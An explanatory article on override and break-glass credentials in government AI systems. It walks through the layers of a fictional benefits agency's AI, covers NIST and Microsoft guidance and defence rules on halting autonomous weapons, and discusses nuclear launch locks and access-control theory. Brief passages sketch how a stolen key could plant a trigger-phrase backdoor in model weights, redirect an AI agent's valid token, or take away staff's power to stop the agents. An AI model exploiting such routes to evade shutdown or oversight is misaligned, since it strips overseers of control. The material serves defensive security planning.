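# Back-door override credentials in government AI systems: why administrators keep them and how they become a security liability

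## What an override credential is and where it sits in a government AI system

An override credential is a password, key, token or account that lets its holder bypass a computer system's normal login or exceed the limits that normally apply. Governments and armed forces keep them so that someone can get in when the normal login fails, and so that staff or suppliers can make repairs. Anyone who steals the credential gets the same power. All this is also true of a payroll server, but an artificial intelligence (AI) system has parts that a payroll server lacks, and some AI programs hold their own logins.

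A person normally has to pass two checks to use a system. Authentication establishes who they are, using a password, a smart card or a code sent to a phone. Authorisation determines what they may do. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, authenticates every morning but is authorised to handle only the claims from her own region. A privileged account carries authorisation over the system itself, so its holder can create and delete other accounts, change permissions, install software and often switch off the logs. An override credential lets its holder bypass part of the normal process. It may work without the phone code, the central login server or a colleague's approval. Most privileged accounts are not override credentials, because administrators reach them through the normal login and under the normal rules.

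The kinds of override credential differ mainly in who holds them and how often they are used. An emergency account, also called a break-glass account, is a documented, highly privileged account that an agency reserves for times when normal access fails. It may go unused for years. Maintenance access is privileged access for the people who repair, update or diagnose a system, and they may need it every week. An outside company that does this work holds a supplier support key, and the agency may not know how many of the company's engineers can use it.

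Other override credentials are created for convenience. A hard-coded credential is a password that a programmer writes into software or its configuration files so that two programs can connect. Anyone who can read those files has the password. A default credential is a factory-set password that works until somebody changes it, and the manufacturer may well have printed it in the manual. Both can be used to get around the login, even if nobody intended that.

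A few more terms describe how an agency can limit this power. Standing privilege is powerful access that stays on even when nobody is using it. With just-in-time access, the system instead grants the privilege on request for a limited time, such as an hour, and then withdraws it. An audited override lets a user exceed normal permissions on condition that the system records the act and somebody reviews it. Threshold approval requires a set number of custodians to act together before access opens, as when two officers each hold half of a password. Revocation means making a credential stop working everywhere, which is harder than deleting one account if six systems accept the same credential.

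### One agency, layer by layer

A fictional agency that pays disability allowances uses an AI system made of ordinary parts. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, reads each claim, summarises the medical evidence and recommends payment, refusal or a closer look. Caseworkers see the recommendation on a web page and decide. For simple claims, the agency also lets AI agents (programs in which a model chooses steps and carries them out in other software) request missing documents and enter payments.

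The model weights are the bottom layer of the system. They are the billions of numbers that training produced, kept as very large files in a storage account. The override credential for this layer is the storage administrator's master key. A thief who has it can copy the files and run the model elsewhere, without any of the agency's restrictions, and revoking the key does not recover the copy. The thief could also replace the files with a retrained version that might behave normally except when its input contains a trigger phrase. A trigger phrase is text that switches a trained model into different behaviour, so it can act as a password inside the model. Deleting the files would also stop the service, though perhaps not immediately, because a server that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep answering until somebody restarts it.

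The serving software is the layer above the weights. It loads the model, receives each request, adds the agency's standing instructions ("recommend refusal only where a doctor has examined the claimant"), filters the answers and sends them back. An emergency login to the servers that run this software gives control over all of these steps. Someone who steals the login can read claims and answers as they pass through. More seriously, the thief can rewrite the standing instructions or send requests to another model. Neither change alters the weights, so an inspector who compares the weight files with the approved version will find no difference. The thief can also stop the service with one command.

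The data store holds the claim files, the medical reports, the reference documents that the model uses and the record of past recommendations. Its override credential is the database administrator's password, or a hard-coded credential that another program uses to fetch records. A thief who has it can read every claimant's medical history without touching the AI. The thief can also change the records, for example by editing a doctor's report so that "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" becomes "can stand for extended periods". The model then summarises the false report accurately, and the caseworker sees a recommendation that looks sensible given the file. If the audit log is in the same database, the thief can delete the evidence of the change as well. Locking the database leaves the model running but unable to read any of the records.

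Caseworkers use only the user application. Its support staff have an account that shows them the screen as any given caseworker sees it, so they can help when someone calls with a problem. A thief with that account could read whatever the caseworker can read and, if the designers were careless, approve or refuse claims in the caseworker's name. An application administrator can use their account to raise a user's permissions or lock out an entire office. Neither account gives direct access to the model's weights.

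An AI agent that enters payments needs a credential for the payment system, typically a token, which is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. If the agency gave the agent a broad token to avoid delays, that token is itself an override credential. A thief who copies it can enter payments directly, without using the model, and the payment system will log them as the agent's work. Someone who controls the serving software can exploit the token without copying it, by changing the agent's instructions so that the agent uses its valid token on that person's behalf. Withdrawing the token stops the agent, but it also stops every legitimate payment that depends on the token.

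In practice the layers are less separate than this description suggests. The serving software needs the database password to fetch claims, so a configuration file on the server may contain it. If it does, a supplier support key that opens the server for routine updates also gives access to the medical records. To know what a thief could do with a credential, an agency has to trace every file and account it leads to. An account's name ("web support", "nightly backup") may not show how much access it gives.

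### Getting in, and overruling the machine

"Override" has two senses that are easily confused in discussions of AI. In computer security, it means bypassing the normal login or permissions. In discussions of automated decisions, it usually means stopping or overruling what the system does. Either can happen without the other. A caseworker can reject a model's recommendation using her ordinary login, and an engineer can use an emergency password to get into the server and read the logs without overruling anything.

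The two senses overlap where a credential controls the power to stop. If the command that halts the payment agents requires an administrator's account, whoever holds that account decides whether the agents run. A thief can halt them in the week when rents fall due, or change the password and leave them running so that the agency's own staff can no longer halt them by that route. The agency can also lose this access by losing the only password. A power switch in the server room works without a login, but it stops every program on the machine and does not recall payments the agents have already sent. It may also be out of reach if the servers belong to a supplier in another city.

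It makes sense to ask who can operate a stopping mechanism, who can disable it, and what credential each action requires. The contract may give these powers to different people than the software does. For example, the agency may have the legal right to order a halt, while only the supplier's engineers have the account needed to carry it out.

### How a documented account becomes a hidden back door

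A back door is any route around normal authentication. Some back doors, such as emergency accounts, are documented, meaning that the responsible officials know about them, have recorded who may use them, and can close them. Others are hidden, either because somebody planted them or because everybody who knew about them has left. The two kinds may be technically identical, since both can consist of a username, a stored password and a set of permissions. The difference lies in the paperwork and people's memories, which both deteriorate over time.

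Suppose a supplier's engineer creates an account at the benefits agency during a move to new servers, and records it in the office's ticket system with her name and the reason. Two years later the agency replaces the ticket system and does not carry over closed tickets. The engineer changes employer. Her old team still has the password in a shared file, and she may still have it in her notes. Meanwhile a backup program has begun to use the account every night, and an administrator, tired of the alarms, sets the monitoring system to ignore it. His successor finds an account he cannot explain, and leaves it alone because he suspects that deleting it would break something important.

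Nobody acted maliciously, and each step saved somebody some trouble, but the agency now has a powerful account with no owner, no alarm on its use, and a password shared among an unknown number of people. Nobody has a list of the places that accept the credential, so the agency would have to guess where to revoke it. An intruder who finds the shared file gets the same access as if he had planted the account himself.

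### *WarGames* and the first presidential directive

The best-known back-door password in a military AI system is fictional. In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a Seattle schoolboy looking for computer games dials into an American military computer that simulates nuclear war and can launch one. After two older hackers tell him that designers often leave themselves a secret way in, he researches the computer's designer, an early AI scientist named Falken, and guesses that the password is "Joshua", the name of Falken's dead son. The password still works, although Falken now lives on an island under an assumed name. The film also illustrates the second sense of override. When the computer tries to launch missiles by itself, the officers cannot log in to cancel, and they dare not unplug it because disabling it would trigger a launch.

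In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalled asking Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, whether an outsider could reach a computer like the one in the film. Ware dismissed the official assurances and told him that many of the staff would "leave an open door so that they can work from home over the weekend." Lasker was recalling a conversation from decades earlier, so his account proves little about the actual computers, but it does describe insiders leaving a way in for their own convenience. Specialists already knew of the danger, since US Air Force analysts had described planted "trap doors" in 1974.

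President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Both the White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) and the Reagan Library's list of his film screenings give that date. The account of what followed comes chiefly from journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. On 8 June, Kaplan writes, Reagan retold the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress, then turned to General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, following Kaplan, quotes his question as "Could something like this really happen? Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?" A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was "much worse than you think."

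The diary confirms that Reagan met congressional leaders that morning to discuss an economic summit and arms talks with the Soviet Union. It does not record the question, but a log of movements and meetings would be very unlikely to include it. The retellings by MEL Magazine, New America and the Modern War Institute at West Point all draw on Kaplan, so they are not independent confirmation.

Fifteen months after the meeting, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive described government systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and other technical exploitation. It set up a steering group of senior officials and a committee to write operating policy, and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handled codebreaking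 and communications security, national manager for the field. Congress later cut back the NSA's role. The published text, with one passage withheld, contains no rule about passwords or emergency accounts.

It is hard to say how much of this the film caused. The CIA's copy of *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft, carries a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the group first met on 29 August. The sheet describes the inclusion of computers as a significant change of scope and the NSA's part as controversial, but does not mention *WarGames*. The timing fits Kaplan's account, since the group met less than three months after Reagan's question, but the directive it was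 rewriting predated the film. Reagan's question seems to have encouraged work that the government was already set up to do, and perhaps helped to bring computers into it.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

Secret credentials become public mostly when something goes wrong, such as when an intruder uses one, an employee uploads one by mistake, an auditor finds one, or a lawsuit forces somebody to describe one under oath. An emergency account that is used as intended and then locked away again leaves no public trace. Known cases will therefore overstate how often override credentials end in disaster, though they will also miss thefts that nobody has noticed. Nobody outside government can say how many such credentials exist, so outsiders can't calculate how often they fail.

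Few of the public cases involve an AI system itself, such as a model that an agency runs or the software that serves it. More involve a system that holds an AI system's data or code, and others involve general government computing with no AI. These ordinary cases are more relevant to some layers of an AI system than to others. They apply to the benefits agency's database, where a leaked administrator's password does the same damage whether a model or a clerk reads the records. They also apply to most of the server and the web page. They are much less useful for understanding stolen or altered weights, or an agent that follows an intruder's instructions using its own login.

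In a court case, a complaint contains one party's allegations, and a sworn statement contains what one witness claims to know. Neither is a finding by the court, and a judge may resolve the case without deciding who held the password.

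## Rules and design documents: the reasons for keeping emergency access

The checks that keep strangers out of a computer system can also keep out the staff. A login depends on servers, phone networks, certificates and people, all of which sometimes fail, and somebody usually has to log in to repair them. The fictional benefits agency shows how a small fault can lock out the people who would fix it, and an army unit shows what happens when the connection to headquarters fails.

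### Five failures

If a faulty update takes down the agency's central login server, caseworkers can't log in to their web page. The AI payment agents keep running because their tokens are valid for a few more hours, so they pay claims that nobody can look at. The administrators who could undo the update are locked out too, because they log in through the same server. An emergency account that works independently of that server lets an administrator start repairs within minutes. Without this override, somebody has to drive to the data centre and restore the server from a backup.

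Facebook had a similar problem on 4 October 2021, when a maintenance command cut its data centres off from the internet. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that the failure also disabled the engineers' repair tools and their backup network. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

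Administrators who know their passwords can still be locked out if they lose their second factor. If they all receive their login codes by text message or phone call and the mobile network goes down, the codes can't arrive, and the administrators can't choose another method without logging in. Microsoft, whose Entra ID service checks logins for organisations that use its cloud, gives this as one reason to keep an emergency account. It also describes a lockout caused by approval rules. An organisation makes every top administrative role available only on request, with approval, and then the last approver leaves. The system would normally let active top administrators approve requests instead, but none are active, and nobody can become active without approval. The organisation would then have to convince the supplier's support staff that it owns the account, and an impostor could make the same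 claim.

Certificates, the small signed files that let one computer check the identity of another, cause trouble because they expire on a fixed date. Suppose the certificate of the agency's internal issuing authority lapses at midnight because the employee who used to renew it has changed jobs. The data store then rejects connections from the serving software, so the model runs but can't fetch any claims. An administrator could fix this quickly but can't log in to the servers, because staff log in with smart cards that depend on the same authority. Someone might try setting the clocks back a day, but that would put false times in the payment records. With a local account, the administrator can still log in, because the server checks the password against its own files.

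An army unit runs an image-recognition model on a server in a vehicle to find enemy vehicles in drone footage. The server checks logins with headquarters by satellite, and jamming cuts the link. Officers who used the machine last week can still log in for a while, because the server has stored their login details. But the captain who ran it is in hospital, and her replacement can't log in because she has never used it before. A local emergency account would give her access, but the enemy may capture the vehicle and the credential with it, and headquarters can't revoke an account on a machine it can't reach.

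In the last case everyone can log in, but the AI is doing the wrong thing. The payment agents start paying claims twice, making forty wrong payments a minute. The duty engineer notices, but she needs a manager to approve the access required to stop them, and the manager is in a meeting. If approval takes twenty minutes, the agents make 800 wrong payments. A credential that lets her stop them immediately would prevent most of the damage. The argument is even stronger for a weapon about to fire on the wrong aircraft, when even one minute is too long.

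I find no good answer to these cases that does without some second route.

These reasons justify less power than administrators may want. The engineer who stops the payment agents needs a credential that can only halt them, and the administrator who repairs the login server needs control of that server. Neither needs to read medical reports. The theory of lockout and compromise covers how much safety an agency gives up by adding each credential.

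### What NIST's catalogue requires

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy measures, called controls. Each agency selects controls based on how much harm a failure would do. The current version is the fifth edition, published in 2020 and since amended up to release 5.2.0. Many controls contain blanks for the agency to fill in.

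One such control, AC-2(2), requires systems to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a period the agency chooses. Its wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary And Emergency Account Management*, appears to forbid the emergency accounts that administrators want. NIST's reason is that automation is more consistent than relying on administrators to delete accounts when convenient.

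The conflict is mostly about vocabulary. NIST uses "emergency account" for an account created during a crisis, perhaps without the usual approvals because time is short. In its discussion of the parent control AC-2, carried by STIGViewer, NIST uses "account of last resort" for an account that already exists for use when the network is down. Such accounts stay available and have no automatic removal date. Microsoft calls them emergency accounts. An auditor and an administrator could therefore both quote NIST accurately and still disagree about whether to delete the same account.

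In the same discussion, as Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* shows, NIST lists emergency accounts, which are created in a crisis, with guest and anonymous accounts among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit because of the added risk, but it leaves the decision to the agency.

NIST's control AC-3(10), on audited overrides, requires the agency to define who may override the automated access rules and under what conditions, and the system to record each override. NIST's examples of valid conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organisation's critical work. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might open a claim from another region because the claimant has threatened suicide and the usual caseworker is away. She can open only that file, and the system records the access under her name for her supervisor to see. This kind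 of override is much less dangerous than an administrator's password, because a thief who stole her login would leave a trail and gain little control over the system.

Dual authorisation, control AC-3(2), is the simplest form of threshold approval. It requires two authorised people to approve selected commands or actions. NIST recommends considering rotation of the duty to make collusion between the same two people less likely. It also warns agencies to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response. The benefits agency could sensibly require two approvals to copy the model weights or delete the audit log, since these actions are rarely urgent, but let one person stop the payment agents.

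Suppliers' remote repairs fall under NIST control MA-4, which covers maintenance done over a network ("nonlocal maintenance"). The agency must approve and monitor the work, allow only tools that its policy permits, require strong authentication, keep records, and close the session and its network connection when the work ends. Ordinary remote repair can meet these requirements if someone at the agency opens and closes the session, but an always-open supplier support key that nobody watches would violate several of them.

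Control IA-5(7) prohibits unencrypted static passwords and keys in applications and other stored files. A static credential stays the same from one use to the next. NIST counts a stored string as unencrypted if a program can use it exactly as it is, even if it looks scrambled. A long random token in the payment agent's configuration file therefore violates the control.

An agency can comply with NIST's standard selections without adopting all five. The baseline for a moderate-impact system, one whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm, includes AC-2(2) and MA-4. It leaves out audited override, dual authorisation and the ban on embedded passwords. Agencies add these three if they or their overseers think them necessary.

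### Microsoft's account in the safe

NIST leaves most details to the agency, whereas Microsoft gives detailed instructions for one product. Microsoft advises keeping at least two emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role permanently active. This role carries very high privileges in the organisation's Entra ID service. The accounts should exist only in the cloud, so that a failure of the organisation's own login servers can't disable them, and neither the credential nor the device that holds it should expire. These instructions concern general computing, not AI, though an agency that runs its AI in Microsoft's cloud would depend on the same accounts.

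Microsoft also tells customers to exempt these accounts from any login policy that could block them, such as a rule that admits only approved laptops. If the emergency account has to meet the same conditions as an ordinary account, the same failure may disable both. The exemption deliberately weakens the organisation's defences and creates the kind of standing privilege that just-in-time access is supposed to eliminate.

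The remaining instructions are meant to compensate for this security gap. Administrators should keep the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations and use the accounts only from a secured workstation. Every login should trigger an alert, and a team should review the logs to decide whether the login was a drill, an emergency or misuse. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days and after personnel changes, and change the safe combinations when someone with access leaves.

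Microsoft once allowed emergency accounts to rely on a password alone. NVISO's *Emergency accounts last call* (2024) told administrators that from 15 October 2024 anyone opening Microsoft's main administration sites would need multifactor authentication, with no exception for emergency accounts. This stops the easiest attack, in which somebody reads a password off a piece of paper, but brings back the risk of losing the second factor. Microsoft prefers a passkey, a cryptographic credential that can be stored on a small hardware key and doesn't need a phone network. It also permits certificates, but these normally expire, so an agency that chooses them has to reconcile that with the instruction that emergency credentials must not expire.

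Identifying who used the account is harder. Microsoft mainly recommends not tying it to any individual, so that it remains usable when people leave. The login record then shows only the account, and investigators need the safe's sign-out sheet or a camera to identify the person. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative, which improve accountability but increase the number of powerful credentials to protect.

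Governments have adopted the same design. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, includes break-glass accounts in the baseline configuration of its blueprint for government cloud systems. ASD's *Break glass account setup* does not prescribe the baseline settings for every organisation.

### Draft controls for AI

NIST is also writing AI overlays, which are selections of its controls adapted to particular technologies. These might eventually settle how emergency access should work for model weights or AI agents. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST had planned a full draft on predictive AI by June 2026, but the project page still lists an annotated outline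 from January as the latest text.

In that outline, NIST (2026) applies least privilege to software services and AI agents as well as people, meaning that each should have only the access its job requires. Organisations should consider giving each training process, model server and monitoring agent its own identity, and should limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources. For the benefits agency, this would mean replacing the broad payment token with one that can enter only the payments the agent is supposed to handle, so a thief who copied it would gain much less access.

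NIST's list of proposed controls, which it describes as incomplete, names no control specifically for emergency accounts or remote maintenance. The omission may matter little, because NIST assumes that the agency has already applied the moderate baseline, which includes AC-2(2) for emergency accounts and MA-4 for remote maintenance. But the outline gives no guidance on how to combine unshared identities with the shared emergency account whose credentials Microsoft advises keeping in a safe, or on who should hold the emergency key to a model's weights. Its two worked examples are predicting machinery failures and screening job applicants. NIST plans separate volumes on generative AI and agents.

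### The power to stop an AI system

The Department of Defense has had a rule on stopping autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as its latest update. The 2023 text, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off.

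The older version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from starting to select new targets by itself if it lost contact. The officers in the stranded army vehicle, by contrast, want their software to give them more power when headquarters goes silent. Both positions make sense, because a person takes over in the vehicle and nobody does on the unmanned platform.

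The directive requires a way to stop the weapon but does not specify who holds the credential, how many people must agree, or what happens if the credential is lost. An armed service could comply with a button that any operator can press or with a command that needs a senior officer's code, and the consequences of theft would be very different in each case.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public one.

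Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week. Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. According to his summary of the existing policy, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". His letter describes his fears about the rewrite and is not evidence of its contents.

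The memorandum also orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. A support key that lets a supplier change the model unsupervised would plainly be a problem under this order. So would a private off switch, even though the supplier may be the first to notice that its model is misbehaving. The argument over how much control a supplier should keep later figures in the court dispute about Anthropic's Claude models. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but leaves the rules for accounts and passwords to later policies. Part of the guidance will be in a classified annex, so the public may never see it.

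Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output. Those people must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters for the payment agents because cutting their power halfway through a batch could leave the agency unsure which claimants it had paid. A safe stop might need to finish the current payment and block the next.

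The benefits agency would be covered if it were in the EU, because the Act treats AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The duty has not yet begun, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

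### Nuclear launch locks

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the conflict, although the locks involved are not AI systems. A government wants a weapon to work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A lock makes unauthorised use harder, but it adds a part that can break. It also requires a code, which may not reach the people with the weapon if a war destroys communications or kills the people at headquarters who have it.

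American concern about unauthorized use of nuclear weapons grew around 1960, when the United States kept them at allied bases in Europe, sometimes with very few American guards. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links on weapons assigned to NATO. A permissive action link is a coded switch that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number. The crew guards the weapon, but a higher command holds the code, so neither a rebellious crew nor a thief can use the weapon immediately. Later versions lock after a few wrong attempts, which stops a thief from trying every combination. However, a saboteur could use this feature to disable the weapon, and a frightened officer could disable it by mistyping the code.

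The sides disagreed about which failure was more likely. Civilian officials worried about theft, mutiny and accidents, while commanders worried that a lock would make the deterrent unreliable and that an enemy who knew this might strike first. Britain relied more on its officers. The BBC's *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (2007) reported that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a cylindrical key like that of a bicycle lock, and needed no code from outside. The Royal Navy had resisted coded locks, arguing that senior officers could be trusted to obey orders.

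Bruce Blair, a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles in the 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, described how operators got around a lock they didn't want. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had coded locks installed on the missiles in the 1960s, and that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command in charge of the missiles, quietly set every code to zeros. The launch checklist, he said, told crews to make sure no other digit had been dialled by mistake. By his account, the command began using real codes in 1977, and McNamara was outraged when he learned of the zeros decades later.

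The Air Force denied Blair's account. Foreign Policy's *Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never ‘00000000’* (2014) reported a statement to Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. On the natural reading, this contradicts Blair. But the United States has never fired a Minuteman in war, so the statement could be true even if the panels had been set to zeros for years. Blair had worked in the launch bunkers, and a checklist item is a fairly specific thing to remember, but he was writing some thirty years later. Without a published copy of the checklist, the question remains open.

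Even if Blair was right, a stranger could not have launched a missile by dialling zeros, because launching still required officers to turn their keys together and crews in more than one control centre to act. The codes were meant to restrain the crews themselves, and a code known to every crew could not do that. It would have been in effect a default credential, kept on purpose because the operators cared more about missiles always launching when ordered than about preventing unauthorised launches.

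### What the documents leave out

If Blair's account is accurate, a researcher who read only the policy would have concluded, as McNamara did, that the missiles were locked. The researcher would have had to see the panel or the crew's checklist to learn otherwise. Likewise, an agency's written break-glass procedure doesn't show whether the emergency access works. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that organisations which don't test these accounts may discover in a real crisis that the credentials have expired, the accounts have been disabled, or the alerts don't work.

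Rules for military AI have this problem too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, about the principles in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them, but four said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, as the memo encourages.

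The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and did not test passwords or emergency accounts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the memo is "not a department instruction", so departing from it is not the same as breaking a binding rule. The office that helps teach the principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

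## Theory: the balance between lockout and compromise

Access control can fail through lockout, where people who should have access can't get it when they need it, or through compromise, where someone who shouldn't have access gets it. An override credential makes lockout less likely and compromise more likely. The classic principles of computer security mostly concern compromise, and later work on emergency overrides tries to account for lockout as well.

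### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, which limits each user and program to the access needed for the job. An all-powerful emergency account violates this principle almost by definition, because nobody knows in advance which repair the emergency will require. A credential that can only halt the payment agents is consistent with it.

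Separation of privilege means that opening something valuable should require two separately held keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. Administrators can satisfy this principle by keeping half of a password in each of two safes instead of the whole password in one envelope.

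Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly applied this to recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when administrators most want to skip the check. An emergency account can partly meet the requirement, since the server still checks its password. But the principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and a shared account doesn't identify a person. If a system stores the results of earlier checks, it must also update them when somebody's authority changes. The army vehicle that has lost its satellite link can't do this, so it would go on accepting an account that headquarters had cancelled.

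Fail-safe defaults mean that nobody has access unless a rule grants it. An emergency account is compatible with this principle because somebody granted its permissions on purpose, but a server that admits everyone whenever it can't reach the login service violates it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of emergency accounts, because the exit only has to let people out, while an emergency account lets in anyone who has the password, including a thief.

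Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, its builders should review it carefully and show that they have dealt with the trouble or that it doesn't matter. An emergency account could pass such a review. The principles help in assessing the risk of an emergency account, but give little help in assessing its value during a lockout. Saltzer and Schroeder did count it as a security violation when an intruder stops a legitimate user from working, but they classed accidental breakdowns as a matter of "reliability" and mostly left them aside. The faulty update that locks out the benefits agency's administrators is an accidental breakdown.

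### Allow first, check afterwards

Povey (1999) objected in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In his example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and can't print her proposal because somebody has changed the printer settings. She knows how to fix them, but she lacks permission and the administrator isn't there.

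Povey divided actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow, dangerous ones, which they forbid, and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need more privilege than the user has. Ordinary access control blocks questionable actions. His alternative, optimistic security, allows them and records them. An administrator later reviews the record and can undo the action, punish the user or withdraw the privilege.

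This works only if somebody can undo the action. Povey therefore required each permitted operation to come with a compensating operation that returns the data to a valid state, and an append-only log with enough information to run the compensating operation. He built a prototype for Unix called tudo. A user types "tudo" before a command and enters her own password. The program monitors the command's file operations, checks each against the rules, and copies any file before the command changes it. If the administrator disapproves of a change, the program can restore the old version.

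Povey explicitly assumed that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need to exceed their permissions, and that administrators can repair what goes wrong. He thought the approach was unsuitable for accounting systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, and better suited to hospitals, where people work together under time pressure.

Povey also found a case that his program couldn't handle. If a user loosens the permissions on the system's password file, the administrator can restore them the next day but can't be sure what the user did in the meantime, and the user can plausibly call the change a mistake. Povey had no clear way to reverse messages sent over a network either. He concluded that least privilege was good advice after all.

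### Break-glass models

Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, wrote that too little access is effectively a denial of service to people trying to do their jobs. A designer can accept this without allowing everything that isn't dangerous. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, proposed exceptions that an organisation writes down in advance and switches on when needed.

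Their model starts with a regular policy, the rules for an ordinary day, and adds emergency policies that each allow everything the regular one allows and something more. If A(p) is the set of actions that policy p allows, then

$$A(p_{\text{regular}}) \subset A(p_{\text{emergency}})$$

for every emergency policy. Switching one on can therefore never take away access that somebody already had. When a user makes a request, the software tries the regular policy, then the active emergency policies, starting with those closest to the regular one. It uses the first that says yes.

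An emergency policy can carry obligations, such as writing a detailed log entry or asking the user to confirm that she is exceeding her normal authority. If the software can't fulfil an obligation, it must refuse access. After a flood, for example, a manager at the benefits agency might switch on a policy that lets any caseworker read claims from the flooded region. A caseworker who opens a claim sees a warning, confirms and gives a reason, and can then read the file but not change it. If the log server is down, she can't open the file because the software can't record her access.

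NIST's audited override requires much the same thing in less formal terms. The design gives a thief less to steal than a password in an envelope does, and Brucker and Petritsch cite the loss or theft of emergency accounts as a reason to avoid such accounts. Part of the risk moves to whoever can switch on the emergency policies, since an intruder with that power could relax the rules for every caseworker at once.

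The greater limitation of break-glass models is that they work only while the software making these decisions is running. They help an administrator when the rules are too strict for the situation, but not when the login server has crashed.

Newer designs narrow the exception further. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) covers cases where a doctor needs a patient's records but can't get the patient's consent. The software determines the type of emergency from verified evidence and releases only the smallest set of relevant records. That would limit what an impostor could read, but if the software misjudges the emergency, the doctor may not get the record she needs.

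### Harm that nobody can undo

All these designs rely on a log that survives, and Saltzer and Schroeder had already explained why it may not. They compared recording a compromise, instead of preventing it, to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the owner will know. Breaking into a computer usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase the traces. A caseworker's override is fairly safe in this respect because she can't alter or delete the log. An administrator with an emergency account often can, unless the agency sends the log to a separate machine that the account doesn't control.

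Someone also has to review the override log. If caseworkers override the rules ten times a month, a supervisor can call each one. Reviewing 200 overrides a day at three minutes each would take ten hours, and the supervisor would probably start approving entries without reading them. Hospital access logs give some idea of how often staff use overrides.

Punishment deters employees because they have jobs to lose. It does much less to deter a thief abroad who uses a caseworker's stolen login, because the log shows the caseworker's name. The confirmation screen doesn't stop the thief, who can click "yes".

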